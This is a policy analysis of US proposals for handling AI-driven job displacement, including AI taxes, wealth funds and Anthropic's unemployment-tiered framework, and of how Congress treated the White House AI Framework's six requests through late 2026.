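A tax on AI use could raise money for displaced workers and slow automation. It might apply to a company's computing power or to tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process and developers often charge for. Brookings traces the idea back nearly a decade to Bill Gates's "robot tax", which he hoped would pay for retraining and give society time to adjust.

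The argument for new revenue is that the government taxes income from capital more lightly than income from work. In the most disruptive scenario that Dynan and colleagues examine, all of AI's gains go to rich owners of capital. They assume a 15% tax rate on those gains, compared with the 25.9% that the richest fifth of households pay on average. After 30 years, federal debt is lower by 49% of GDP than it would have been without AI. If the rich received part of the gains as wages, the reduction would be 94% of GDP.

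But a token tax is a blunt way to correct this. Two accounting firms that use the same amount of AI would pay the same tax, even if one dismisses its bookkeepers and the other keeps them and takes on more clients. Companies could also move some of their computing abroad to avoid the tax. A tax on job losses would be more precise but would bring back the problem of proving what caused them. Anthropic suggests possible taxes on tokens, computing power or revenue but proposes no rate, so there is no way to estimate how much they would raise.

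Congress could instead change existing taxes. The legal scholar Zachary Liscow favours raising the top rates on personal and corporate income and ending a rule that lets heirs avoid tax on past capital gains. These changes would reach AI fortunes without having to define an AI company, and would avoid the legal uncertainty over a federal wealth tax like the one Sanders and Khanna propose. Another option is to abolish payroll taxes, which would cut the cost of labour by roughly 15%. But those taxes fund Social Security and Medicare, and many people feel they have earned the benefits by paying in.

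### Public wealth funds and basic income

With a public wealth fund, the government would own shares in companies and use the returns for public services or payments to citizens. It could borrow to buy the shares, betting that they would earn more than the interest on the debt. It could also require companies to pay some of their tax in shares. Dynan and colleagues argue that public ownership may last longer than a tax, because a narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax rate more easily than it can give up a stake. Companies that work hard to reduce their taxable profits also have less reason to hide money from their shareholders, who would include the government.

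The fund carries considerable risks. Much of AI's value may build up before companies go public, so the fund might have to invest early and accept some prominent losses. Politicians might also use its shareholder votes to favour friends or interfere in companies.

Anthropic prefers to start with individual accounts. Congress has already created accounts for children, and the government contributes $1,000 for each child born from 2025 to 2028. Anthropic would extend the accounts in stages to all working-age adults, starting with young people entering work and people in occupations exposed to AI, and would let people spend the money on retraining or moving. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also proposes letting the accounts hold stakes in AI companies.

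These accounts grow slowly. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, $1,000 becomes about $2,400 in 18 years, less than three weeks of Dana's old salary. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts would not cushion job losses in the near future. Holding AI shares would also make them riskier, since their owners could lose savings and jobs in the same slump. Anthropic was preparing to sell its own shares to the public, so it would benefit from more buyers.

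A universal basic income would pay everyone, whether or not they work. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying each person $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. They cite a survey of 12,000 Americans in which 67% said a future where most people had no traditional job would be mostly bad. When asked how people should get an income in such a world, 39% chose guaranteed public jobs and 31% chose a universal payment.

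### Anthropic's three levels of disruption

According to Brookings, Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to publish an economic policy framework. The company released it in June 2026 and tied its proposals mainly to the unemployment rate.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts, wage insurance, grants for training linked to employers, and tax credits for firms that move workers into new roles |
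| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, aid for hard-hit industries, and monthly payments to people who have used up their benefits or cannot find a first job |
| Above historical peaks | Income support that moves towards a common minimum, more public spending on jobs such as teaching and care, and possibly a basic income, wealth funds and new taxes |

Anthropic shares the White House's interest in training and better data, but its proposals go much further. It would require AI companies, including itself, to report on how customers use AI and how this affects workers. At 10% unemployment, it would support rules to slow displacement, as long as they applied to every firm. It admits that some measures suited to a temporary shock could make a lasting one worse because they tie people's income more closely to having a job. If the shock lasts, it expects to phase out some of its early measures,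 though it would make wage insurance more generous. It also warns that tax credits could keep inefficient firms in business or attract fraud.

Anthropic says it is willing to pay its "fair share". Fortune (2026) reports that it committed $200 million to research on economic policy, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested taxing "relevant companies" or capital gains to pay for a basic income. But Anthropic does not yet advocate any specific tax. It reserves the most expensive measures for a level of unemployment that may never come, and it can keep selling the technology in the meantime.

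### Waiting for better evidence

With unemployment at about 4%, few of these proposals look urgent. Dynan and colleagues see an advantage in waiting, because Congress could then design help for the people AI had actually harmed. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* likewise favours targeted policies over sweeping ones, because AI's effects will be uneven.

Help could arrive too late, because it takes time to collect data and more time for Congress to agree. When Chinese imports destroyed many American factory jobs, much of the policy debate came only after the damage was entrenched. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, which Equitable Growth published in November, argues that uncertainty does not justify failing to help workers now. Dynan and colleagues suggest starting a small, modernised TAA, or passing a law that would start one automatically if unemployment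 stayed above a set level. Either would cost little if AI turned out to be harmless.

The unemployment rate could be a poor trigger, however, because it counts only people who are looking for work. In the economists' most disruptive scenario, AI permanently displaces about 6% of workers, but unemployment rises by only two percentage points because most of those displaced leave the labour force. If unemployment started at 4%, it would reach 6%, well short of the 10% at which Anthropic would expand support.

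Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI may already be slowing hiring rather than raising unemployment. Under Anthropic's plan, graduates who cannot find a first job would get payments only at the 10% level, although young people show the clearest signs of harm today. Anthropic does say governments should watch other measures, including wages and the share of people in the labour force. Congress could base help for new jobseekers on the employment rate of people in their early twenties in exposed occupations, but it would first need federal surveys large enough to measure that rate reliably.

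## Has Congress acted on any of the six requests?

Congress does not appear to have enacted any of the six requests by early December 2026. Over the summer, House committees approved bills on federal data, AI research and AI education, several of them unanimously, but the bills still needed a vote by the full House. Meanwhile, the administration went ahead with parts of the Framework on its own.

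House Republican leaders pledged in March to act on the Framework. Reporters were more doubtful. Three days after its release, Bloomberg Government published *Trump AI Framework Heads for Uphill Battle in Uncertain Congress* (2026). In April, *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework*, a briefing from the higher education technology association EDUCAUSE, judged, correctly so far, that proposals both parties liked, such as workforce development, might move faster than preemption. It also correctly cautioned that nothing was guaranteed, especially in an election year.

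### The American Leadership in AI Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced H.R. 8516, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 27 April, five weeks after the Framework. It covers more of the six requests than any other bill. It has sections on the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), an AI Workforce Research Hub, AI literacy, preparing schoolteachers and pupils for AI, and centres of AI excellence at community colleges. Its table of contents lists no sandbox. It also lists nothing on overriding state AI laws, which probably made it easier for a Democrat to lead the bill.

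The bill would write CAISI into law as a research and testing office. It would give CAISI's director no new enforcement powers and give no agency any new regulatory authority. Sharing data would be voluntary for companies, and no federal or state agency could use the data they shared to regulate them. That restriction would encourage companies to be open, but it might also prevent another agency from acting on a developer's disclosure to CAISI of a dangerous flaw in its model. It is less clear whether the restriction would also cover what CAISI discovered in its own tests.

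This is very close to what the White House requested, as is the bill's support for industry-led standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, would run a website to help companies find and join international standards work. It would also pay up to half the cost of holding standards meetings in the United States. Shorter trips would help small firms and consumer groups a little, but the grants would go to the meetings' hosts, not to attendees.

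The bill authorises $10 million for CAISI for a single year, and the section on CAISI would expire after six.

### The Great American AI Act

In June, Obernolte released a much larger package with the Democrat Lori Trahan, two more Democrats and two more Republicans. This 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* begins with rules for frontier models. It overlaps with three of the six requests because it would also write CAISI and NAIRR into law and provide for monitoring AI's effects on the workforce.

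For three years, the draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. A state could still restrict how a lender uses AI to refuse loans, but it could not make the model's developer publish a summary of its training data, as California does. The Framework asked for broader preemption.

House Democrats rejected even the narrower version within hours, and unions and consumer advocates opposed it too, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake". His group had already begun advertising against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's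 attention to catastrophic risks but thought it offered too little protection in return for what it took from the states.

The draft would replace state safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules for frontier developers, so it offers something in exchange for preemption. The main difficulty with this bargain is that a state legislator who wants to regulate some future danger in model development would have to wait three years, and Congress might not deal with that danger either.

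In July the sponsors removed the frontier rules and introduced them separately as the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The workforce provisions fell outside that bill's purpose, so the split left them without their most prominent legislative vehicle.

### Senator Blackburn's draft

Senator Marsha Blackburn's March draft overlaps most with the request for research on jobs. It would require reports from employers, including companies that wouldn't volunteer bad news. But the reports would mostly count jobs, so they would provide more information about displacement than about tasks.

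Her draft would also preempt fewer state laws than the White House wants.

### What the committees approved

Smaller bills got further. On 25 June the House Science Committee approved ten bills on AI and data centres, eight of them with no votes against.

The AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act, which passed 29–0, would have NIST write voluntary guidelines to help agencies prepare their datasets for training AI models. An amendment requires the guidelines to respect privacy law. The Act is useful but modest, because agencies already have guidance on open data and the White House asked Congress for resources.

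The committee also voted 29–0 to approve the CREATE AI Act, which would make NAIRR permanent. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, fears that advanced AI research could otherwise happen only "behind closed doors by large companies", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

His bill on CAISI, the AI Security and Innovation Act, passed by the same margin, but the members could not settle how much funding the office should get. The bill authorises $20 million a year for six years, while Congress appropriated at most $10 million for 2026. Obernolte called the bill's amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year, which would add $480 million over six years, but he withdrew the amendment because he did not know the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire. The vote shows that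 both parties want CAISI to exist, but not that they agree on how much it should do.

Two bills deal with AI education at the National Science Foundation. The NSF AI Education Act, which passed committee 33–0, would fund scholarships, fellowships and professional development. The committee added workshops to identify what researchers still don't know about how AI affects children in the classroom, which partly addresses the complaint that the White House hadn't asked anyone to study this. The LIFT AI Act, which would fund AI literacy materials and teacher training in schools, passed committee 34–1. The one opponent did not explain his vote.

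The committee voted down an amendment for up to eight AI centres at community colleges or technical schools, although Obernolte's bill with Lieu has a section on such centres. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Democrats complained that Republicans had defeated some of their priorities and kept others from coming up. One Democrat said the majority had threatened to pull a bill if she offered her amendment on data centres' effects on nearby communities.

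On the request for research on jobs, the committee approved the Workforce for AI Trust Act 35–0. Under the bill, NIST would describe the tasks, knowledge and skills that AI-related work requires. That would help people design courses for AI specialists, but it would not measure how AI changes jobs such as bookkeeping. An amendment from Representative Emilia Sykes comes closer to the request by adding research on how AI affects jobs, local economies and consumer costs (Office of Rep. Emilia Sykes, *Rep. Sykes Secures Adoption of Workforce Amendment*, 2026).

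The House Education and Workforce Committee was more divided when it approved the K-12 AI Literacy and Readiness Act on 21 July. The bill would help schools spend federal money on AI education. Legis1, a site that covers Congress, reports that the committee's senior Democrat, Bobby Scott, objected that existing law already allows this. He is right, and the Education Department had told schools so a year earlier, so the bill would mostly give them more certainty. Democrats also asked how the administration could promote AI in schools after eliminating the Office of Educational Technology.

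### The record, request by request

The table lists the bill closest to each request. A dash means the available summaries of the bill give no dollar amount for that purpose.

| Request | Closest bill | Stage reached | Money it would authorise | Executive action without Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory sandboxes | SANDBOX Act, and a financial sandbox in the CLARITY Act | No action on the first by June; the Senate failed to advance the second in September | — | Agencies have withdrawn some rules and guidance |
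| AI-ready federal data | AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act | Approved by House committee | — | Open-data guidance and the Genesis Mission |
| No new rulemaking body | AI Security and Innovation Act, on CAISI | Approved by House committee | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | Voluntary testing, and case-by-case control of model releases |
| AI training in existing programmes | K-12 AI Literacy and Readiness Act, and NSF AI Education Act | Both approved by House committees | — | AI Literacy Framework, and guidance on school and job-training funds |
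| Task-level research | AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Introduced in the Senate | About $22 million through 2030 | Official exposure ranking; the AI Workforce Hub has apparently not opened |
| Land-grant institutions | American Leadership in AI Act, which would coordinate research by the Agriculture Department and NSF | Introduced in the House | — | An order telling the agriculture secretary to prioritise AI research and teaching |

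The White House asked Congress not to create a new rulemaking body, and Congress has not created one, but only because it has not acted on the issue. It has not endorsed the request, and the three bills to create a regulator in the Commerce Department conflict with it.

The land-grant request has made the least progress of the six. Coordinating research between two agencies would not send extension agents to farms or start 4-H club projects. Nobody seems to oppose the request, but no one is sponsoring it as a standalone bill, and members of Congress have little to introduce because it doesn't specify a price or a programme.

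The executive actions are also uneven. The administration can issue guidance on job-training funds at little cost and without a new law. It has made the least progress on a sandbox that waives statutory requirements, which does require a new law.

### Why popular bills stalled

Preemption is part of the reason, because the Great American AI Act combined NAIRR, CAISI and research on jobs with a limit on state laws. A Democrat who liked the other provisions had to accept that limit to support the bill. But this bundling cannot explain what happened to the Science Committee's bills, which moved separately. Republican leaders may have held back popular bills to make a later deal on preemption more attractive. That is a familiar tactic, though there is no direct evidence that they used it here.

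The committee system also makes a comprehensive AI bill hard to pass. The Speaker sent H.R. 8516 to seven committees: Science, Energy and Commerce, Agriculture, Oversight, Education and Workforce, Judiciary, and Ways and Means. Each can ask for changes to its part or delay it. Sponsors can avoid this by writing a bill that falls under one committee, and the Science Committee oversees NIST and NSF. That helps to explain why so many of the approved bills ask NIST for voluntary guidelines or NSF for education programmes. A bill to change what job centres, apprenticeships and extension offices do would have to go through other committees.

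The November midterms also left Congress less time to act. The House left for a five-week recess days after the July committee meeting. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the next recess until the House had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026). Instead, the House went home early and was not due back until after the midterms (McDaniel, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*, 2026).

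Lack of time is a weak excuse for not passing the least controversial bills. The House can pass them under a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and requires a two-thirds majority. At that rate, debating all ten Science Committee bills would have taken less than seven hours. The House did find time on 16 September to pass a bill on data centres' electricity costs, which matches a request elsewhere in the Framework. Santaliz (2026), in *House votes to curb AI data center costs*, notes that the bill gave members something tangible to show voters on a heated election issue. Guidelines for formatting federal datasets were unlikely to win many votes in November.

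Less than two weeks later, Johnson stood beside the president and AI executives at the White House and promised "steady hands" but offered no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). By then the administration was getting voluntary commitments directly from companies. Those commitments probably reduced the pressure on Congress to act on safety, and they did not advance the requests that depend on federal money.

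### The defence bill and the budget

A stalled bill can still become law if Congress attaches it to one that has to pass. Kraus (2026) writes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has happened through the annual defence bill. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the 2026 version, though many concern the Pentagon's own use of AI.

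Defence bills can also include civilian measures. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which H.R. 8516 would amend to establish CAISI, was part of one, so a few pages on NAIRR or federal data would fit. Supporters of preemption tried unsuccessfully to add it to the defence bill in late 2025, and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*, 2025).

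By mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its 2027 defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The two chambers still had to agree on one text, which gave sponsors of the smaller AI bills a last chance to add them.

New funding looks less likely. A stopgap law funds much of the government until 11 December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), a draft dated 8 December, would extend it to 19 March 2027. The draft would provide full-year funding only for Congress, military construction and veterans' programmes. The Labor and Education Departments would spend nearly half the financial year on temporary funding, with little freedom to start anything new.

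### What lapses in January

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then expires. The unanimous committee votes will have no legal force in the next Congress. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text the following day, but each bill will need a new number and normally a new committee vote before it can reach the floor. The Great American AI Act and Blackburn's proposal began as discussion drafts, so they can be revised and reused.

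Executive orders, agency guidance and appropriations already in law do not expire when the Congress ends. The Labor Department's AI Literacy Framework and the Genesis Mission will still exist on 4 January, and a stopgap funding measure that runs to March would also carry over.

The bigger change is that Democrats will control both chambers and decide what comes up for a vote. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) reports this result and says it could bring a federal AI standard and tougher oversight. Democratic chairs could quickly revive the bills on data, NAIRR and AI education, since Democratic members have already voted for them, and could bring back the proposal for community-college centres that Republicans defeated. The SANDBOX Act would have much poorer prospects. Preemption in the form the White House wants also looks unlikely. Hashim and colleagues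 call its absence from the three frontier bills "a remarkable shift".
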